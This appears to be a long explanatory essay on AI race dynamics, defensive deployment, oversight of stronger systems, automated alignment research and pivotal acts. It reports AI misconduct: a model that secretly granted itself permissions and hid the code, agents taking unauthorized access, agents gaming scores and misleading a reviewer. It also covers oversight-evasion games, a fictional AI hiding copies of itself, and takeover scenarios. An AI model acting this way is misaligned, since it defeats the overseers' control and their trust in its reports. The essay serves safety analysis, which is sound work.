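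The developers would also be among the victims. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that but doubted anyone could enforce such an agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how self-interest alone might produce restraint. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company gets too far ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low enough, they race. If it is high enough, waiting for safety research to catch up is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen,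 depending on what each company expects the other to do.

In this model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. But in one version, the companies could still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can advance.

Information about rivals also has a different effect in this model than in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In their race, knowing a rival's strength encourages gambling, because the teams choose once and cannot respond. In this model companies can respond, so seeing a rival slow down gives each a reason to slow down too. If companies can hide their progress until release, one that speeds up again can build a larger lead before anyone reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The long periods of internal use described earlier are also a problem for this reason.

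All this works only if the companies agree about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, but it treats the cost of an unaligned system as an objective fact and acknowledges that different beliefs about that cost could change the result. *Racing to Ruin* allows for a rival that will never stop. If companies think they are likely enough to face one, they race until disaster in every equilibrium, even when both would have preferred to stop. If Karnofsky is right that many developers do not believe in the risks, such suspicions are reasonable.

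The shared interest is therefore a good reason to think that a race is avoidable, especially among a few companies that can see what the others are doing. It is a weaker reason to expect restraint from people who download a similar system months later, because they did not pay to train it and may have no profits to protect. If one of them is reckless, the leading companies' restraint will have delayed the danger by only a few months, unless somebody can stop that person or the leaders' safer systems can protect everyone else.

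## Could safe AI systems protect the world from dangerous ones?

Even if careful developers stay ahead for only a few months, they could use that time to prepare everyone else. In a strategy called defensive deployment, their safe systems could find weaknesses in important software, watch for attacks and help people respond, so that a dangerous system would meet opposition as soon as it began to act. Safe systems would probably outnumber dangerous ones, because most people want an AI that does what they ask, and governments and companies would support the safe ones. A dangerous system might then be able to do great harm, like a criminal gang, but not to overthrow everyone else. If so, nobody would need to prevent every such system from existing.

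Whether this would work depends on the offence-defence balance, a term from security studies for whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. One measure of it is how much defenders must spend to cancel out each dollar an attacker spends. Defenders with a hundred times the attacker's resources should win comfortably if that figure is $10, but should lose if it is $1,000.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) applies the term to a contest between AI systems capable of taking over the world and equally capable systems that do what their owners intend. (SammyDMartin is Sammy Martin, whose scale of alignment difficulty appeared earlier.) If defence had a clear advantage, the world could rely less on measures that are hard to agree on, such as an international pause. Otto and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain, so the danger might remain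 even if alignment were solved.

### Why better resources might not be enough

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that good systems would fail to stop bad ones in many situations. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human ability or better at most intellectual work. Byrnes thinks attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust their own systems enough to let them act, and defenders have limited resources.

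Byrnes's case is strongest for an attacker that does not care what survives. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he concentrates on misaligned systems that strike early, before societies have strengthened their defences, and especially on attempts to start a nuclear war. Starting such a war might be much easier than limiting the damage. But the attacker's advantage depends on how long the world has had to prepare, and a system that might be unstoppable after one year of preparation might be manageable after ten.

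An incident reported since Byrnes wrote illustrates the problem of trust. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026) mentions an incident from Anthropic's own account, in which an early version of the model inserted code to give itself permissions it did not have, and designed the code to disable itself after running. A sensible owner would hesitate to let such a system alter a power company's network unsupervised. Checking its work takes time, during which a dangerous system can act without waiting for approval. People let software act alone in small matters, such as blocking suspicious emails, so mistrust would matter most when the defensive action was drastic.

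Otto and SammyDMartin emphasise that the law also restricts defenders more than attackers. An AI that obeys its owner has to stay within the law, because the owner is liable for what it does. A security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but do little outside them. A police AI could act only in its own territory, and only after somebody had broken a law. A military AI could act abroad, but other countries might treat this as an act of war. Meanwhile, a hostile system could break into data centres, steal money and use it to hire people.

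Obeying the law would give defenders advantages such as public credibility, legitimate funding and help from the authorities. Governments could also decide in advance who may disconnect a dangerous system and on what evidence. That would save time within one country, though it would not settle what to do about a system abroad whose owner denies that it is dangerous. Otto and SammyDMartin add that looser rules for defensive AI could themselves threaten citizens.

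Finally, an attacker needs only one way in, so defenders have to protect everything. If a country has 1,000 independent weak points and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 37 per cent. The usual answer is several layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. Otto and SammyDMartin warn that this fails if the attacker can win in any single field where winning is enough for a takeover. They call this the "single domain theorem", although it is close to being true by definition. For example, excellent computer security would not help against an attacker who could succeed with a pathogen.

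Attackers have a similar problem, however, if they need to stay hidden for a long time. A plan with 20 steps, each carrying a 5 per cent risk of discovery, has a 36 per cent chance of going unnoticed. Otto and SammyDMartin describe an imaginary logistics AI that passes its safety tests, then secretly places spare copies of its core processes in ancillary systems and gains access to control systems at partner warehouses. Two separate monitors detect unusual network traffic and computing use, and people isolate the AI in time. The story illustrates how layers of defence could work, but it is fiction and so isn't evidence that they would.

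Byrnes doubts that better computer security, international coordination or greater social resilience would be enough. That leaves him with drastic options, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly systems that would not accept human correction. His reasons show that having more safe systems than dangerous ones cannot guarantee safety, but they do not show that defence must fail, because the balance between attack and defence differs greatly from one kind of attack to another.

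### Cyberattack, disease and persuasion

Otto and SammyDMartin estimate the present balance in several fields and say what AI might do for each side. They call the estimates speculative.

| Kind of attack | What defence would need | Which side they think has the advantage | What they are unsure about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Automatic repair of flaws, detection of unusual activity, secure hardware, and mathematical proof that programs behave as intended | Attack, moderately | Whether proof can work for large programs, and how quickly defenders will adopt new tools |
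| Biological attack | Early detection, rapid design of vaccines and treatments, and factories in many places | Attack, strongly | Whether detection and production can keep up with the creation of new pathogens |
| Persuasion of the public | Ways to verify where content came from, and tools that detect manipulation | Unclear, perhaps attack | Whether truth tends to prevail |
| Persuasion of one person | AI advisers that warn of manipulation | Unclear | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |

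Defence looks hardest in biology because it has so many slow stages. People must notice an outbreak, develop a treatment, manufacture it and deliver it to those at risk, all while the disease spreads. Otto and SammyDMartin mention vaccines that would spread from person to person, which would avoid the delay in delivery, but they doubt that these would be legal or that the public would accept them. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a more modest measure that needs no advanced AI and works before an attack begins.

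Defences against persuasion are harder to judge, partly because there is no agreed sign that one has worked. An AI adviser could warn a minister that somebody was manipulating her, but she would then depend on the adviser, and anyone who corrupted it would have an effective way to manipulate her. A well-informed public would not be enough protection, because an attacker might need to persuade only a few people in important positions.

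Otto and SammyDMartin also consider a version of the hopeful argument in which safe systems do so much of the world's work that dangerous ones cannot earn the resources they need. They point out that dangerous systems could still get resources through theft and fraud, where law-abiding systems would not compete with them. A takeover also might not require much money.

### What if everyone has an obedient system?

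The defenders discussed so far want to prevent a catastrophe. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd worries about the world described earlier, in which obedient systems that can improve themselves spread to more and more people. He expects the first AGIs to be obedient because the people in charge of AI projects like power, and because getting an AI to follow instructions seems easier than getting it to act on good values.

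Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by betraying the others, even though all would be better off if nobody did. In ordinary life, people often meet again and can punish a betrayal. Herd thinks the first owner to attack might win permanently, so nobody could punish the attack later. The winner would also tend to be one of the worst people, since a decent owner would hesitate longer before risking mass destruction.

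Herd argues that better network security would not solve this, because an attacker could avoid the networks. The attacker's system could hide, build its own automated factories and grow more capable until it had a weapon that nobody knew how to stop. The risk rises sharply with the number of owners. If each owner independently had a one in a thousand chance per year of ordering such an attack, the yearly chance of at least one attack would be about 1 per cent with ten owners and 86 per cent with 2,000.

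Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, since several rival states have had them for decades without a nuclear war. Herd accepts the comparison but notes that only nine states have them. After discussing his post with readers, he concluded that people could survive with a handful of such AI systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He also considers surveillance by a coalition of AGI owners, which might prevent hidden projects but would seriously reduce privacy.

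One reader replied that if the first attack wins so easily, a well-meaning group could also move first and stop everyone else. Herd agreed that the same abilities would allow this, but he fears that such a group would delay. His scenario also requires a system that can expand greatly in secret. Factories need power, materials and machinery, which other people's AI could look for. If building a decisive advantage took years and left visible traces, the first to attack would have much less reason to expect victory. If it took weeks, obedient systems controlled by many different people would themselves be dangerous, and adding more would not help.

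### Resilience instead of preventing spread

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to prioritize resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, and to reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

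They argue that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or a fraudster, and the text could be identical. It is better to stop the fraud after the email is sent, with email filters, secure browsers and trained staff. These defences work no matter which model or person wrote the email.

They also think nonproliferation would fail. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. If everyone relied on a few permitted models, a flaw in one of them could affect a huge number of users, and society would be badly prepared if somebody leaked the weights. In their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they say restrictions can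 delay proliferation by a few months at most.

Their favourite precedent is the fuzzer, a program that searches for flaws by feeding software vast numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have for years been better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. In biology, they propose screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information. That is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot alone makes an amateur dangerous, but it is less reassuring about a state, or about an AI that can hire skilled people.

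The argument depends on several premises. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. They expect people to remain in control of important decisions, and regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it access to anything critical. The incidents of July 2026 count against this last point, because OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them.

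Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. This also makes defence harder, since organisations such as hospitals and schools would be slow to adopt protective tools, while attackers, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, can avoid those delays. They do not expect a smooth transition, and they admit that American governments have a poor record of funding resilience. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not make AI like earlier technologies, but it partly agrees with their policies, because slowing down defenders would be a mistake if attackers were speeding up.

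Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations would help under almost any view of AI. Early warning systems and whistleblower protections, for example, are useful whether the next danger comes from a fraudster or a misaligned system. The exception is their support for open models and wide access, which they concede could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing both cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

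### What cyber defence showed in 2026

Mythos Preview has provided the best test so far of whether defenders can make good use of a model that would also help attackers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model. Anthropic committed to provide up to $100 million of free use.

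Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser using Mythos, ten times as many as it had found in an older version of Firefox with another Claude model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that many partners also use Mythos Preview to write fixes and to check new software before release.

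Progress was much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. Anyone can use and change open-source programs for free, and small teams or volunteers maintain many of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the following figures, which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compiled from Anthropic's data of 2 November.

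| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entered in Anthropic's public register | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |
| Of these, reported to maintainers but not listed as fixed | 4,866 |
| Of these, listed as fixed | 217 |

The repairs amount to about 0.6 per cent of everything found, or 4 per cent of the entries left after duplicates and withdrawals are removed. But the register is incomplete. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repairs there in September, when Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. The register also cannot include all of Mozilla's 271, since it lists fewer repairs than that in total.

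Many of the unrepaired flaws are probably minor or not flaws at all. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious, and judged more than 90 per cent of them genuine. But Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude considered 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed as minor ones.

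There are not enough people to sort the real flaws from the false ones. By October, according to Poireault, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. This is a mild form of Byrnes's problem of trust, because the defenders cannot yet rely on their fast system without checking its results, and the checking limits how fast they can move.

Even a successful repair can help attackers for a while. Jim Reavis, head of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, warns in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a published repair shows attackers exactly what was wrong, which endangers everyone who has not installed the repair. His organisation predicted in April that attackers would gain more than defenders in the near term. By November, this had not visibly happened with the Glasswing flaws. Garrity found that attackers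 were exploiting almost none of them.

Other kinds of defence may not go as well as Mozilla's. A software company can test its own code in private and, unlike a vaccine maker, can copy a fix to millions of users at almost no cost. The attackers in this case were also people using AI, who may be easier to stop than a capable system acting for itself. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models accidentally broke into had not noticed before Anthropic contacted them.

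Glasswing also depended on restricting access, so it is an awkward example for either side of the argument about resilience. Defenders had a head start because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days to allow time for repairs. If open-weight models are about four months behind, one round of repairs could use up most of the head start. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a few months can be very valuable, but the time helps only organisations with enough staff to use it.

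### How strong would the defence have to be?

The world could tolerate some dangerous systems if its defences were good enough. Suppose people accept a 1 per cent chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe per decade, and each serious attempt by a dangerous system has the same independent chance of getting past the defences. The number of attempts the world could tolerate each decade then depends on how likely the defences are to stop each one.

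| Share of attempts that the defences stop | Attempts the world could afford |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | One a year |
| 99% | One every ten years |
| 90% | One a century |
| 50% | One every 500 years |
| None | One every 1,000 years |

The weaker the defences are, the larger the share of attempts governments would have to prevent. With the defences at the top of the table, governments could concentrate on the most reckless developers and rely on the defences to stop the rest. With defences that stop nine attempts in ten, they would have to prevent almost every attempt anywhere in the world for a century.

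The right row may differ from one danger to another. Ordinary cyberattacks are common and people usually recover from them, so it makes sense to rely heavily on defence against them. If Otto and SammyDMartin are right about biology, there is a much stronger case for denying most people access to the relevant abilities, even if other uses of the same models remain widely available.

Real attempts would not be independent, since an attacker who found a way past the defences could use it again and others could copy it. The defences might also fail all at once if they relied on AI systems that shared a hidden flaw or that stopped doing what their owners intended as they became more capable.

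## Will alignment hold once systems surpass human ability?

Defences that rely on AI work only while the AI stays aligned, and today's alignment methods depend heavily on people being able to tell good work from bad. A person rating a short program can read and run it. If a system writes a million lines overnight, or designs an experiment its developers do not understand, the rater can judge only whether the result looks right. Training would then reward whatever looks right, including mistakes and deceptions that people miss.

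Testing runs into the same difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that developers cannot safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the system itself. This works tolerably well now because misaligned models are often easy to catch, since many write out their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive.

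Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already help develop their successors. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which people and one generation of AI agents look for ways to align the next generation, and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If that chance is low enough, the developer deploys the new generation, which does the same for its successor. People hand over more of the work each time. The plan depends on the first generation not scheming, and on every step being small enough for the previous generation to manage.

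### Do errors build up?

As an invented example, suppose each generation of AI systems has a 98 per cent chance of inheriting the intended aims from the one before. The chance that the aims survive twenty generations is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. If the chance for each generation is 99.9 per cent, the chance of surviving all twenty is about 98 per cent.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar calculation for real systems, of how long it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to a half. This takes about 34 generations with a method that is 98 per cent reliable per generation, and about 693 with one that is 99.9 per cent reliable. At two generations a year, the less reliable method would reach that point after 17 years. If AI researchers shortened the cycle to a month, it would take less than three years.

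These figures assume that nobody repairs a fault, which is too pessimistic if the systems are corrigible. A corrigible system accepts correction, including being retrained or switched off, and helps people carry it out. It might have slightly wrong aims and still report them. Suppose each generation again has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a fault, but nine in ten faults leave the system corrigible, so people can repair them in the next generation with its help, and only the remaining tenth last. The chance of a lasting fault within twenty generations then falls from 33 per cent to about 4 per cent. In this example, preserving corrigibility matters much more than getting every aim right.

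Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* extends this idea to what it calls a "Basin of Good Deference". Systems that start out good enough would make their successors better, like a ball rolling towards the bottom of a bowl. Besides being willing to accept correction, the systems would need the competence and judgement to avoid disastrous decisions. The post expresses fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but uncertainty about how it works, and says it might be very hard to get into.

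Repair also requires somebody to notice the fault. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems that do research are likely to make related mistakes if they share weights, data and training methods. If human raters taught one generation to accept a certain kind of error, it may accept the same error in the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that self-improvement can change the safeguards themselves, so developers must recheck earlier guarantees for each successor.

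There is some experimental evidence that errors can accumulate. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that initially safe open models became less safe over repeated rounds of training on their own outputs, although it tested only two model families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### The sharp left turn

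The examples so far treat every generation as equally hard to align. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that one step might be far harder than all those before it, and called this a "sharp left turn". He compared it to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people eventually became clever enough to invent contraception.

Soares's account was vague enough for members of DeepMind's alignment team to interpret it differently, and the team broke it down into three claims:

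1. A system's capabilities jump suddenly instead of improving gradually.
2. The alignment methods that worked before the jump stop working.
3. People cannot intervene, for example by seeing the jump coming and stopping the training run, or by agreeing on safety standards after a warning.

The analogy with evolution does not explain what would have to happen inside an AI system to make its capabilities jump. Developers can also interrupt training, test the system and take smaller steps, none of which evolution could do. A rapid series of small improvements seems more plausible than a sudden jump, especially once AI does much of the research. That would still be dangerous, but people would have intermediate systems to test, even if they had little time to do so.

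Once systems surpass human ability, an alignment method that needs a person to check every answer would probably fail, but one that uses AI to help with the checking could improve as AI improves. In an experiment from August 2026, described below, methods developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is only mildly encouraging, because people could still judge what the larger models were doing.

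OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and delayed some of its training, but it had missed earlier warnings. A system that hid its new abilities would give fewer warnings.

The full scenario requires all three claims to be true. If each had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the scenario would have a probability of about 12 per cent. But alignment could also fail without a sudden jump, if developers gradually lost the ability to recognise mistakes and kept trusting their tests.

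### How could a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to keep that ability. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. People would not have to do all the checking themselves. In an early test, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chatbot to consult on difficult tasks. People using the chatbot did substantially better than it did alone, and better than they did without it.

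One well-known method is debate. Two systems defend opposite answers to a question, and each attacks the weak points in the other's arguments. After several rounds, a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge might never have found the flaw in a long argument alone, but may recognise it once an opponent points it out.

In recursive reward modelling, people rate a model's work on tasks they can judge, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers use those predictions to train a stronger model, which then helps produce a better rater for harder tasks. They repeat the process as the systems improve.

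Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well oversight works when one side is stronger. They had language models play four games in which one side, the "Houdini", tried to defeat oversight and the other, the "Guard", tried to stop it. They used the Elo system from chess to give each model a separate rating in each role. They compared these with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that served as a rough measure of general ability. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points out of eleven.

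| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer among a group of players by talking to them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, with a third model as referee | 9.4% |

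Debate looks much better than the rest only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, and the estimate for debate at this gap is barely above that.

The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. At each step, the overseer's chance of success is

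1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)),

where the gap is the stronger system's rating in the game minus the overseer's.

Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth a point in the game. Suppose also that the rules favour the overseer by 800 points when both sides are equally able. If the first overseer checks the final system directly, it succeeds half the time. One intermediate system raises the chance of success to 83 per cent, and three raise it to 88 per cent. Adding more hardly helps, because each extra check is another chance to fail. If the rules favour neither side, a direct check succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and adding an intermediate system slightly lowers that chance.

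So a chain of overseers is useful only if checking is easier than deceiving. In three of the four games, greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. Backdoor Code was the exception, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

The percentages in the table don't predict how often people would lose control of a real system. Engels and colleagues used simple games, told the models to behave deceptively, and simulated only single steps of oversight. Real developers could combine several methods and restrict what a system can do. But a real system might be better at deception than a model instructed to deceive, and two debaters might cooperate to fool the judge. The experiment also used models that are now well over a year old. Its most useful result is probably that the success of oversight varies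 so much with the task.

Bowkis and colleagues see a further problem in combining the results of many checks. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing that a system is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and would all miss the scheming if it were, the chance is about 5 per cent. Debate and similar methods can break a hard question into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that these methods do not yet have a good way to combine answers that are connected in this way.

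### Handing safety research to AI

If people cannot keep up even with AI assistance, a more drastic option is to let trusted systems take over the work. Redwood Research uses "deference" to mean having AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with dangers from elsewhere, and making strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-term questions of value, and the AIs would remain corrigible to a group of people or a human institution. A developer could also defer on only some tasks and keep supervising the rest.

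Deferring to AIs is safe only if they are not scheming and they do good work on vague, difficult questions whose answers are hard to check. Even an entirely loyal AI could cause a catastrophe by confidently approving an unsafe successor.

Redwood Research suggests the following order of work:

1. Rule out anything that would make tests of the AI's behaviour seriously misleading. This includes scheming, tampering with its training data, and a tendency to behave differently when it is obviously being tested.
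2. Build tests of its ability and alignment, including evidence that good results on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones.
3. Improve the AI's results without simply training it to pass those tests.
4. Hand over the work once the AI is only slightly above the minimum ability needed.

The reason for the last recommendation is that a weaker AI is less likely to scheme and easier to supervise while people are deciding whether to trust it. A more capable AI should do better research, but the weaker one would probably be fast enough. If people need months to make the handover safe, it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as a human. The first AIs can also decide, after more analysis than people could manage, whether to hand over to stronger ones.

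The post tentatively estimates a better than 90 per cent chance that AIs will manage the risks if they start out well and have a lead of perhaps one month over outside dangers. This is a personal guess, and it depends heavily on the AIs starting out well, since the post mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming. The post describes deferring to AIs in a hurry as hugely risky and says that gaining more time would be much better.

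Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a less demanding goal, to get safe help from superintelligent AI with whatever comes next. People could avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, or handle it by building them safely but using them only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research. They would solve it only if they could safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities. Even if they avoid the problem, they might get many of the same benefits from narrower systems, or from large numbers of fast AIs only somewhat better than human experts.

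Carlsmith requires AIs that are corrigible enough to help keep the next generation safe, or to tell people that they don't know how. If these AIs try their hardest and can't find a safe way to go further, people probably wouldn't have found one either. He doesn't require that the AIs' values be exactly right, or that safety methods work on the most powerful AI physically possible or guarantee safety forever. This fits Karnofsky's doubt that anyone will ever "solve" alignment once and for all.

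Carlsmith pictures people still trying to understand events and make decisions, with AI as a wise and honest assistant, while Redwood Research plans for a stage when human work is too slow to matter. Much of this difference depends on how much time a developer has. A developer far ahead of its rivals could keep people involved for longer, but one with a lead of a few months might have to choose between deferring to AI too early and falling behind. Carlsmith also accepts that his kind of solution might come too late, for example if a misaligned system had already escaped or less careful developers held most of the power.

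### The August 2026 experiment

Researchers have begun to test how much alignment work AI can do. Anthropic found that AI agents could outperform human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on a wider range of problems.

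There were ten target failures:

- deception
- agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs
- making claims that a source does not support
- hiding uncertainty
- seeking power
- exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- social bias
- revealing private information
- obeying malicious instructions hidden in documents
- giving in to tricks designed to get round a model's refusals

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The rules barred the agents from using test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and disqualified any method that noticeably reduced the small model's general ability.

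Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent.

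The contest favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the humans submitted an idea and never got to revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good it is. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to let AI search for promising methods that people can then refine, rather than as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

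Another part of the study is closer to the chain of generations described above. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model than Opus 4.8, looked for ways to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

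This is good evidence that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. However, the two models scored only 156 and 158 on a general index of ability, and people had already decided which failures to look for.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods they reported came from a cheating attempt. The monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

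### Why known failures do not settle unknown ones

People already knew how to test for all ten failures, which may not be true of future ones. If nobody has built a test for a failure, an automated researcher has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and several other limits. Their tests are only substitutes for behaviour in real use, their checks on general ability covered few skills, and they did not find out whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

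Bowkis and colleagues argue that the hardest parts of alignment research are those without a clear score, such as deciding whether a whole body of evidence justifies deploying a system. AI researchers trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Later experiments eventually expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment a developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with clear scores and do not claim that their results apply to problems without them.

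Rare failures are hard to detect even when people know what to look for. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With ten million uses a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures daily. These might be tolerable if they were wrong answers about train timetables, but a single irrecoverable failure would be too many. A scheming system might also pass every test because it recognised that it was being tested.

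Other failures may not exist until a system is able to commit them. A model that cannot carry out a plan lasting several weeks gives little evidence of what it would do with one. Testing for such failures is also slow. The agents in the August experiment could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training to test, but a failure that appears only after days of work might take months to study properly. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get.

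One proposal is to train a model on the failures of past generations of AI systems to forecast those of the next. Developers could compare its forecasts with how each new generation behaved, but they would have the least reason to trust it when a new system differed most from its predecessors.

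## What is a pivotal act, and why was one thought necessary?

A developer with one well-aligned system and a lead of a few months would soon have rivals with unaligned systems. Yudkowsky concluded that the developer would have to use its lead to do something so large that nobody else could build a dangerous system afterwards. He called this a pivotal act. For several years, MIRI thought that if the arrival of AGI went well, an act of this kind would most likely be the reason.

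### Where the term came from

According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the term appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. It did not spread until 2020 and 2021, and most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes nearly everything. Curing cancer does not count, because the danger from AI would be the same afterwards. Arbital calls this a "guarded term", meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch. For example, a researcher applying for an AI safety grant might prefer to write about robotic cars putting lorry drivers out of work. He could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are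 more likely to start an AI arms race. Each link is possible, but his paper would be only one of thousands of tiny influences on the outcome.

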